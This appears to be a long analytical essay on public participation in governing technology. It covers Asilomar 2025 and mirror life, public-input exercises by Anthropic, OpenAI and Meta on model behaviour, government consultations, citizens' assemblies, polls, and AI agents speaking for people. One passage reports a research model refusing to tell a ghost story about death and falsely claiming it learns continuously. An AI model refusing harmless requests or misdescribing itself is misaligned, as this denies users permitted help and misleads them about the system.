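About 300 people met at Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025, fifty years after the first conference. The organisers, who included the historian Luis Campos and the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, invited ethicists, lawyers, security specialists, artists and students as well as biologists. The agenda included subjects that the 1975 organisers had left out, such as biological weapons and the release of altered organisms, and newer ones, such as artificial intelligence in biology. The guests were far more varied than in 1975, but the organisers had chosen them, and no panel of ordinary citizens helped draft the results.

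Participants at the meeting wrote short appeals, called entreaties, rather than rules. Others could sign the ones they agreed with, so they didn't all have to accept a single statement. The disadvantage was that no agency was waiting to adopt the entreaties, as NIH had been in 1975.

One of the appeals opposed creating mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things use mainly one form of each. Natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to it properly, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. If it could find enough food outside the laboratory, it might spread through people, animals and plants with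 little to stop it.

*Confronting Risks of Mirror Life*, published in *Science* by 38 scientists in December 2024, warned that nobody should try to build a mirror cell unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. Nobody could yet build one, and the scientists thought the ability was at least a decade away. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working towards a mirror cell herself but stopped, much as Berg had put off his own experiment in 1971. The group included immunologists and ecologists, who were scarce at the first Asilomar conference.

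This is about as good as scientist-led deliberation gets. The researchers spoke up early, published a long technical report for others to check, and argued against work that some of them had wanted to do. A citizens' assembly could hardly have found the hazard, and it's hard to imagine one voting to make the bacteria.

At meetings in Paris and Manchester later in 2025, researchers discussed the harder question of how far short of a living mirror cell they should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could help chemists make drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror organism. Biologists can estimate how large a step, but patients who might need the drugs and everyone who would bear the risk have as much right to an opinion on whether to take it. So far the discussion has been mostly among scientists,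 funders and policy specialists.

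## AI companies ask the public how models should behave, 2023–2026

The rules for how a chatbot answers come mostly from the company that sells it, whereas scientists drafted the first rules for recombinant DNA and ministers decided about GM crops. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce more of it. The developer then trains the model further so that it answers some requests, refuses others and keeps to a certain tone. Since 2023, three large developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have asked members of the public what rules their models should follow.

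### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, a method in which its staff write a list of principles, called a constitution. The model being trained produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and a model judges which answer in each pair better fits a principle such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive." Training on many such judgments makes Claude more likely to give the preferred kind of answer. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written list more easily than the opaque choices of the hired raters developers relied on before.

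In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, let members of the public supply a list of principles for how an AI model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The organisers invited only people who had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. Pilots without this filter had attracted more junk answers.

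They assumed the filter wouldn't skew the sample much, because 58 per cent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. But far fewer people discuss a product at home than have heard of it, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI. For their discussion groups, the organisers of GM Nation? had instead excluded anyone who already knew much about the subject.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements but can't reply to one another. The organisers wrote the first 21 statements, and anyone who had cast 30 votes could add more. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators kept 275 statements, removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and any that this kind of training couldn't put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.

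### How Polis measures agreement

Polis places people who vote alike close together on a map and then divides the map into opinion groups. It found two groups here, one nearly twice as large as the other. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees and multiplies the shares together. The result, called group-aware consensus, runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that 700 people belong to group A and 300 to group B, and that they vote on two statements.

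| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 98% | 60% | 86.6% | 0.98 × 0.60 = 0.59 |
| Statement 2 | 86% | 86% | 86.0% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 |

Slightly more people agree with statement 1, but statement 2 scores much higher because neither group objects to it. In the experiment, a statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution, so only statement 2 would have qualified.

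The organisers took the 95 highest-scoring statements, which put the cutoff at 0.723, because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. Matching that number made training safer and the two lists easier to compare, but the organisers had no democratic reason for the cutoff. The score also depends on how many groups the software divides people into. If 85 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.52 with four.

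*Alignment as Jurisprudence* calls the process a kind of majority rule, in which principles that most participants chose would govern everyone else. That is true of the users, but the formula protects dissenting groups among the participants. At this threshold, a statement fails if fewer than 72 per cent of any one group agree with it, however popular it is with other groups.

But this protection also excludes disputed questions. One statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither reached the threshold, so the constitution included neither. It also had no rule for which principle should win when two conflict, which left that choice to the model. Huang and colleagues found high agreement overall and hoped that public participation might transcend partisan divides. But people can easily agree that a chatbot should be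 honest and kind, and companies have a greater need for guidance on the questions this method excludes.

### From statements to a trained model

Staff merged similar statements and rewrote the rest as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution had 75 principles and shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's, which had 58. The participants put more weight than Anthropic on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Four of Anthropic's principles told the model to avoid offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public constitution, based on statements that only Americans voted on, had no equivalent, although the organisers had included a statement about non-Western perspectives among their first 21.

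The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
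| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

A gap of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer one model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this gap only just statistically significant. They also label the score "harmfulness" in their results table, which would reverse the finding, so the gap is weak evidence. The clearest difference came from a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't give it enough information. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. These were 2023 models, far weaker than those of 2026, so their scores are useful only for comparing the two lists of rules.

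On political questions, the public model's answers resembled the opinions of every American political group slightly less than the other model's did. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, it was following the participants' wish for impartiality, and people may not want a chatbot to repeat their opinions back to them.

Individual answers show how hard it is to turn a principle into behaviour. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model answered that it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view. But the public model also refused to tell a scary story about death. Participants had approved a principle favouring the response that is "least scary", though few of them can have meant that a chatbot should refuse to tell a ghost story. In line with another principle, which favoured answers that show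 learning and improvement, the model claimed that it was designed to learn continuously, which was misleading at best. Participants never saw examples of how their principles would affect a model's answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing them some next time.

The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. More than a year after the experiment, *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

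The invitation had told participants that they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab". Anthropic did train a research model on their rules, but it kept its own constitution for the models it sold. It later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024. The exercise therefore had a small but traceable effect on a commercial product, which GM Nation? did not.

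### OpenAI's grants and its Model Spec

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. It said the results would not bind its decisions, at least for now. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. One winner tried to derive rules from judgments on particular cases, as courts do, and another had a chatbot interview people about their values. The grants mainly funded methods of consultation, not specific rules, so they gave OpenAI little to adopt or reject. In January 2024 it set up a Collective Alignment team, which OODA Loop reported would collect public views on how its models behave and "encode" them into its products.

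In 2024, OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* said that the company wanted to consider much broader public input in future and was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

OpenAI published the results in *Collective alignment* in August 2025. The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and all could read English. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained the rankings, without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same answers using the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and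 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weaker evidence of support for the Model Spec than it looks. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had already learned from data on human preferences. The model might have agreed with the participants fairly often whatever the Spec said.

OpenAI's researchers, and in some cases a model, then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and the company's internal reviewers decided on them. Nobody went back to the participants to ask whether the proposals were what they had meant. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the exercise, gives an example of each outcome:

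- OpenAI adopted a clearer rule that its models may write political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as the material doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them.
- It refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people, which many participants had favoured, because of the risk of individual targeting on a huge scale.
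- It deferred erotica for consenting adults, which a large share of participants supported and which OpenAI had already intended to allow in principle. It wanted more research and better safeguards first.

In these three cases, participants got what they wanted immediately only where the company already agreed with them. OpenAI was probably still right to refuse, because a participant who judges one conversation at a time sees a message written for one voter, which may look harmless, but not the millions of messages a campaign could send. But OpenAI had chosen the prompts, and it could have described the danger to the participants and asked them again instead of treating their silence about it as a reason to discount their view.

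It did at least publish what it had refused and why, so it came closer to meeting IAP2's standard for reporting back than Beckett did when she approved GM maize.

In January 2026 the company released more of the same participants' answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) contains about 15,000 criteria for good answers to 986 prompts. The researchers drafted some of the criteria and participants wrote the rest. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context, but the shorter version included neither request.

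Hitzig and colleagues then tested how well the criteria predicted people's rankings of new answers. When they used the criteria to score two answers, the higher score matched the crowd's combined ranking in about 75 per cent of pairs, but matched an individual's choice in only a little over 60 per cent. Guessing would match 50 per cent. Rules that suit the crowd on average will therefore often disappoint individuals. The researchers stress that the criteria represent the participants' views, not OpenAI's. They offer the data as a way to see where a model's behaviour departs from what people want, but the company made no commitment to close the gap.

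### Meta's forums

Meta, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, gave participants a chance to hear evidence and argue with each other. With Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, it has held community forums in which a sample of people answer a survey, read briefing material, discuss it in small online groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. Researchers can compare the two surveys to see whether people changed their minds, which they can't do with a single round of voting or ranking.

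Meta's forum on generative AI in October 2023 had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. By the end, majorities accepted that a chatbot may draw on a user's past conversations and may seem human, as long as users know. Both conclusions were acceptable to Meta, which had already partly decided whether chatbots should seem human when it announced chatbots with the faces of celebrities the month before.

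In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026) reports that these forums have grown into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. He also writes that people saw many of the early attempts to gather public input as "nice to have" and easily kept them apart from core governance. This admission carries some weight because Rose helped to build Meta's programme and wants more public involvement.

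The companies have continued to seek public input in 2026, but none of the three has agreed to let the results bind the models it sells. In March, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* described investment in public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. In January, Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

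### What the companies left off the agenda

All these exercises were about how a finished model should answer. Anthropic gave participants the most freedom by letting them write their own statements, but the question on their page was "What rules should our AI follow?" Someone who thought Anthropic should build its next model more slowly, or not at all, had no sensible place to say so, and a moderator could have removed the statement as irrelevant. OpenAI controlled the agenda more tightly by choosing both the prompts and the answers.

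In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) list the stages of AI development at which the people affected could have a say. The first is deciding whether to build a system for a given purpose at all, followed by choosing the data, designing the model and setting the goals of its training. They observe that a few people still make many of the important choices. AI companies have mostly consulted the public near the end of the development process.

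The word "democratise" can hide how limited this is. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and four colleagues, one of whom also worked on the public constitution, separated four things that people mean by democratising AI:

- use, when more people can use AI systems
- development, when more people can help to build or adapt them
- profits, when more people share in the money that AI makes
- governance, when more people influence the decisions about it

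A free chatbot lets more people use a model but gives them no say over it. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, lets more people take part in development, because anyone can then download the model and alter it. But the company may also have made an irreversible decision for everyone else, one that a public with real influence over governance might have rejected. Seger and her colleagues therefore warned against treating wider access as democracy. The exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did involve the public in governance, but only in a small part of it.

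The consultations also covered many of the questions on which the public has the weakest claim to be consulted. That claim depends on harm people can't refuse, and a user who dislikes a chatbot's manners can switch to another one. People who never use a chatbot can still suffer from an accident or from someone else's misuse of a powerful model, and the decisions that affect them most are which models a company trains, how it tests them and when it releases them. The rule on political targeting is an exception, because mass tailored propaganda would affect voters who had never used ChatGPT, and OpenAI protected those voters by overruling its participants.

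### Participation without power

The companies have reasonable grounds for keeping the final decision. Nobody elected or appointed the thousand paid or volunteer respondents to represent them, and the respondents aren't accountable if a rule causes harm. OpenAI's reviewers considered matters that participants hadn't seen, such as whether a model can reliably tell what a user intends. A binding survey would also give a great deal of power to whoever chose the prompts, which in 2025 was OpenAI. Adopting the public constitution unchanged would have removed Anthropic's instruction not to give an impression of medical authority. The participants weren't obviously wrong to omit it, though, since caution about medical questions also means less help for people who can't easily see a doctor.

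These are good reasons not to treat a survey as a vote, but they don't show that the company should be the one to decide. An elected government could also weigh expert advice against public opinion, and voters could remove that government.

Critics make the harsher charge that such exercises let companies claim public backing while giving up nothing. Machine learning researchers now call this "participation washing". Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, made a similar complaint in 1969. She argued that consultation by itself is a form of tokenism, because it doesn't ensure that anyone will act on what people say. OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of its work on public input, so the critics are right about at least part of the motive. Huang and colleagues wrote of their own experiment that they didn't take lightly the prospect of invoking the public's will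 to justify a model's principles, and that their method could do harm by distracting from decisions about how companies are organised and governed.

There is little sign that these exercises won the companies much trust. According to Rose, American anxiety about AI has intensified since 2022. The exercises have been more useful for outside scrutiny. Anthropic and OpenAI released their participants' answers, so outsiders can now check where a model differs from what a sample of people asked for and press the company to explain.

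A technology company can choose to be bound by its users' votes. From 2009 Facebook let users vote on changes to its policies, and in November 2012 it proposed ending these votes. Roughly 669,000 users voted on the proposal that December, and about 88 per cent of them opposed it. The result would have been binding only if 30 per cent of all users, some 300 million people, had voted, and Facebook went ahead. The company, now called Meta, has since agreed to obey rulings on individual posts by an Oversight Board, whose members are experts appointed to the board rather than elected by users.

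## Governments and civil society ask the public about AI, 2023–2026

Unlike a company that surveys the public about AI, a government can turn the answers into law that binds every company. Since 2023, governments have mostly asked for written comments. Belgium's foreign ministry and a Swiss university have instead brought together people chosen by lot, and campaigners want the United Nations to include similar groups in its talks on AI.

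### Three calls for comment

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared calls for comment in three countries. Australia's industry department asked how it should support responsible AI. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked about AI models whose weights anyone can download. Colombia's science ministry asked about its draft plan for the ethical and sustainable adoption of AI.

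| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Replies | 510, of which 447 are public | 326 | 73 |
| Individuals | 161 | 241 | 1 |
| Firms and business associations | 136 | 39 | 18 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 25 | 42 |
| Charities and campaign groups | 65 | 17 | 3 |
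| Government bodies and others | 19 | 4 | 9 |

The Colombian column isn't quite comparable with the others, because the form had a question about which sector people worked in. A lecturer who replied as an individual would count as academia.

Aaronson and Moreno criticise the governments for doing little to reach anyone except insiders. NTIA announced its call mainly at Washington think tanks and in the official register, and asked 9 main questions and 52 sub-questions. Colombia gave people nine days to reply and didn't attach the draft plan to the announcement, and one respondent complained of trouble finding it. Aaronson and Moreno also object that less than one per cent of each population replied, but this is the weakest part of their case. The British debate on GM crops collected over 36,000 forms and still gave a misleading picture of public opinion, while a few hundred comments can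 contain most of the arguments worth hearing.

The governments also showed little sign of having used the replies. Colombia published its final plan six days after comments closed and said citizens had improved it, but the plan kept the structure and content of the draft and didn't mark any changes. The head of NTIA said in a speech on 21 March 2024, six days before comments closed, that his agency had listened to people's concerns. That July, an NTIA report advised against restricting open models for the time being. Anonymous commenters had argued strongly for open models, but the report didn't show whether their comments had influenced it.

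Australia's consultation was rather better than Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge. The government held 12 meetings with a total of 549 participants, and in January 2024 it published a response that linked people's concerns to particular measures. One was a temporary group of experts to design "guardrails", meaning safety requirements for AI. Aaronson and Moreno still place Australia at the same level of participation as the other two countries because, in their view, none of the three really changed its policies. But Australia met at least part of IAP2's standard for reporting back. The consultation's influence didn't last, because in December 2025 the government published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory guardrails it had been considering.

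### Canada's sprint and the consultation against it

In October 2025 Canada's innovation ministry, ISED, held a 30-day online consultation, which it called a national sprint, on a new AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations took part, the most in any consultation in the ministry's history, according to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026). They gave about 64,600 answers in total, so the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions.

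The ministry mainly asked how to speed up the adoption of AI, help Canadian AI companies grow and build more computing capacity, though it also asked about safety and public trust. The digital rights group OpenMedia complained in *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest* that the ministry had asked "almost nothing about the harms and risks side". Respondents raised harms anyway, and the ministry recorded worries about lost jobs, privacy or the environment under nearly every heading. Many people also warned of an investment bubble. Framing seems to have mattered less here than in a poll because people could write what they liked, but the ministry did not ask them whether Canada should adopt AI faster at all.

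More than 160 organisations, academics and campaigners signed an open letter against the sprint, and some of them set up their own People's Consultation on AI, which opened in January 2026. Its organisers asked "whether–and how–AI should be adopted", and gave people a guide to holding discussions in their neighbourhoods. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports that the organisers sent 65 submissions to the prime minister and two other ministers on 30 March. Several groups worried about lost income, and one discussion group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI. The Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted compulsory human rights assessments of the AI systems that public bodies use. A group of Vancouver parents objected that people talk about AI as if it were inevitable.

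In a covering letter that Marita (2026), a participant, forwarded to a mailing list, the organisers explained that these groups had stayed out of the sprint partly in protest and partly for lack of capacity. The organisers ended the letter by asking the government to acknowledge receipt, if possible. The request was reasonable, and it shows the weakness of a consultation that no decision-maker has agreed to listen to. The boycott also meant that some of the best-informed critics of the government's approach were missing from the replies that officials had promised to read.

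Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the strategy on 4 June 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) describes it as built on extensive national consultations. It includes measures respondents had asked for, such as stronger privacy law, free AI courses and more Canadian control of the technology, but the government may have favoured these already. It also aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, although many respondents had urged caution. According to a Canadian Press report, Narcity's *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy*, the strategy calls low public trust and poor knowledge of AI "binding constraints" on the technology's growth, a view close to the deficit model. The government also promised new laws against some of the harms people feared, which is a better answer to distrust than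 free courses.

### Sixty Belgians and the AI Act

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a citizens' panel on AI while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. The ministry sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people at random (Agence Europe, 2024). They met on three weekends between February and April, heard from experts, and wrote nine messages about what they wanted from AI. The first was that AI should help people at work without replacing them, according to *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024). *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, an account by the panel's facilitators, Missions Publiques, says that the members produced a vision of what is and isn't desirable rather than a list of recommendations.

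They presented it on 25 May 2024, too late to change the most important European decision on the panel's subject, the AI Act, which is the EU's general law on AI. The European Parliament had adopted the Act in March, and the member states had given it final approval four days before the presentation. According to an account from Press Club Brussels, EU policy didn't sufficiently reflect the panel members' worries about deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound) and AI's effect on the environment. This information would have been more useful a year earlier, while legislators were still negotiating the Act.

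The official reaction was warm and vague. Dubravka Šuica, a vice-president of the European Commission, congratulated the 60 members on an impressive amount of work and hoped that politicians would "learn to trust citizens a bit more too". The members had produced a vision, which is easier to praise than to carry out. If they had asked for a specific amendment, the Commission would have had to accept it or explain why not.

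### Forty citizens in Lausanne

The assembly in French-speaking Switzerland made specific proposals. The AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they chose the members. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses. 734 of the people who received a letter filled in a questionnaire about AI, and 177 of them were willing to take part for four days. The organisers then drew 40 names, weighting the draw so the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

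Only about one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, so selection depended mostly on who was willing to take part. The volunteers were more often university-educated than the people who had only answered the questionnaire (49 per cent against 44), and less often politically on the right. Weighting the draw brought the share of graduates down to 38 per cent. Weighting couldn't correct for interest in AI, because nobody knows what the other 6,266 people think about it.

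The assembly met over two weekends in November 2025. On the first two days the members heard a professor from EPFL's AI centre, two members of parliament and a speaker from an association for science and politics. They sorted their concerns into eight groups, reduced these to five on the third day, and drafted and voted on proposals on the fourth. The organisers count 20 proposals, though their final list contains 19. The main ones were:

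- a new federal office for AI, and lasting public funds for AI research
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
- an independent body to audit whether AI systems meet ethical standards
- a federal task force against cybercrime that uses AI

The members also wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". They wanted politicians to act faster, but didn't propose slowing AI's development. They wanted limits on the decisions that AI systems may take by themselves, and wanted everyone to be free not to use AI.

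The members' proposal for more AI research funding deserves some suspicion, because they named EPFL as a possible recipient after spending four days as its guests and hearing its professor twice. They may have found him convincing. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and universities were already the most trusted institutions in the survey. Still, the result would have been easier to believe from an organiser with no interest in the answer.

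On average, members said they viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start. Participants in the British discussion groups on GM crops had mostly become less favourable, so learning about a technology does not consistently raise or lower support for it. The Swiss assembly had no comparison group either.

No government had asked for the Swiss assembly or promised to respond to it. Its organisers call the proposals a working basis for academic and political debate, and plan to look for ways to bring them into future decisions.

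### The UN dialogue and the campaign for a citizens' track

The Belgians and the Swiss could not speak for people in Uganda or Bolivia, who will be affected by the same AI models. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and other organisations. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Citizens' Track on AI is campaigning for ordinary people to have a permanent part in the Dialogue, through local assemblies in many countries and a worldwide citizens' deliberation. Its supporters include the Global Citizens' Assembly and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI.

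The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the Geneva meeting. On 31 July it published recommendations for the next dialogue, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies. The citizens' track is still in preparation and has no results to judge.

Anyone with the toolkit can hold one of the plan's local assemblies, so these may reach people who never reply to an official letter. But together they won't represent the world, because keen organisers will hold more of them. A lottery of the world's population would be fairer, though each member of a 100-person assembly would stand for about 80 million people. The UN dialogue cannot make rules for AI, so the citizens would be advising a meeting that can only advise. They would have more influence if particular governments promised beforehand to reply to them.

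### What polls find, and what they ask

Polls are much cheaper than assemblies, and in those from the United States, majorities favour caution. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. Fifty-eight per cent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent that it would go too far.

Pollsters have also asked how fast AI should be developed. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly. Nine per cent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. That autumn the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It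 reported that 64 per cent thought such AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and that 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

The 80 per cent in the Gallup poll accepted slower AI development in exchange for something else they wanted, which is different from supporting a slowdown for its own sake. Someone who cares only about data security, and has no view on how fast models improve, would give the same answer. The question also left out other drawbacks of going slowly, such as later medical treatments or a rival country getting ahead. The 64 per cent in the other poll combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban, and the two groups would disagree once someone produced that proof.

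The Swiss survey shows how much the form of a question matters, even when the same people answer. Respondents first said how concerned they were about each problem on a list. Later they could choose up to two subjects that Swiss AI policy should put first.

| Subject | Very or extremely concerned | Chose it as a priority |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and personal data | 65% | 68% |
| AI that is too powerful or out of control | 63% | about 40% |
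| Job losses | 59% | about 17% |

People worried about these three problems almost equally when they could worry about everything, but four times as many picked privacy as jobs when they had to choose. The last two figures in the right-hand column are conversions, because the organisers published shares of all answers given (36.4 per cent for privacy, 21.3 for uncontrolled AI and 9.1 for jobs). Since 68 per cent of people chose privacy, each person gave about 1.87 answers, and multiplying the published shares by that number gives shares of people. Someone could use the same survey to argue that the Swiss fear for their jobs, by quoting 59 per cent of people, or that they don't, by quoting 9 per cent of answers.

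A poll also records people's opinions before they have had much reason to think about the subject. Seventy per cent of the Swiss respondents wanted public authorities to regulate AI strictly, but 53 per cent said they weren't familiar with AI, and 27 per cent didn't know who should be mainly responsible for governing it. These results show support for regulation but don't settle who should do what. The 40 people who went on to the assembly had to decide what an AI office would be for and who would pay for retraining, and they had to defend their ideas to people who disagreed. The poll is the better guide to whether voters will welcome regulation, but a government that wants to know which regulation they might accept after hearing the arguments will learn more from the assembly.

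### Machines that read the replies

Large consultations produce more text than officials can easily read. Reading Canada's 64,600 answers at one minute each would have taken one person about 27 working weeks. ISED used four language models to identify common themes and sort the answers by subject and sentiment. Human reviewers then checked and refined the results. The ministry said this saved months.

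The ministry's summary says respondents "strongly emphasized" the need for AI talent, but BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* points out that it doesn't make clear who or how many held this view. The answers had already been sorted, so they should have been easy to count. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist (2026) found that the section on the government's 28 expert advisers made trust and safety look like a settled aim, although some advisers wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would hold Canadian firms back. Geist relied on AI summaries of his own, so he was partly comparing one AI summary with another, but anyone can check his examples against the advisers' reports, which the ministry published.

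ISED has also posted a dataset of the responses. For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit counted keywords in the public's replies and found ethical harms about as prominent as economic growth. A keyword count can't distinguish a person who fears job losses from one who thinks the fear is silly. Officials could do better by publishing the categories with the number of replies in each, and having people sort a random sample by hand to see how often the models missorted replies.

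### Agents that speak for people

A bolder proposal is to have AI agents represent people in policy discussions. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent interviews one person about a policy question, then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other people's agents. Another model redrafts the policy during the discussion.

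The researchers began with invented characters instead of people. In 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents, every group agreed as soon as the rules allowed. Human groups rarely do this, so the researchers switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task that forces conflict. They measured each character's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one the character wanted. The score is 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If a character wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the score is 80.

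In nearly 6,000 of these discussions, agents had more influence if their characters included instructions to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their wishes in numbers. Agents also did better if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of the four other models. In a real consultation, people who had a better agent or knew how to instruct one would therefore have more power. Confident speakers already have an advantage in public meetings, but everyone in the room can see it.

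The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, with quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and party. Each of them went through three procedures in random order and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 10:

- Taking part in person, in a discussion with four AI agents, scored 7.6.
- Sending an agent to the discussion scored 6.9.
- Giving an interview to a single AI model, which then wrote the policy alone, scored 6.1.

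Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and taking part in person, based on a questionnaire after each procedure. The same calculation gives lower figures on two other measures, 58 per cent from a direct comparison of the three procedures and 40 per cent from the ratings people gave during the discussions. On fairness, the agents closed 82 per cent of the gap, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

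The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. In the discussion that people attended "in person", all the other participants were chatbots, and none of the 746 people deliberated with another human. When asked to compare agents with a discussion among people, they split evenly, but they had to imagine the human discussion. The experiment shows that people like sending an agent nearly as much as deliberating with four chatbots themselves. It doesn't show whether agents could stand in for a citizens' assembly, and it measured people's satisfaction, not the quality of the policies.

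Some of the learning expected from deliberation still occurred when agents took people's place. People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after their agents had met, compared with 15.4 after taking part themselves. But an agent can only represent the opinions its owner held when interviewed. In the British jury on embryo editing, parents heard from people living with the conditions the parents wanted to prevent, and an agent could not have been briefed beforehand on how the parents would respond.

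Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it. The most sensible use may be to let people contribute to many small decisions that they would never show up for in person. They also suggest sending agents into discussions of confidential company and government material. The case for this is much weaker, because people who can't see the evidence can't tell whether their agent argued well or whether they would still have agreed with it.

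## Whether the public should help set the pace of frontier AI

AI companies have asked people how a chatbot should behave, and governments have mostly asked how their countries should adopt or regulate AI. In these exercises, they did not ask how fast anyone should build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The pace affects even people who never use a chatbot, because it determines how long testers and regulators have to prepare for the next model. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in one country, or in all of them, build AI above a specified level of capability.

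### From Asilomar to the White House

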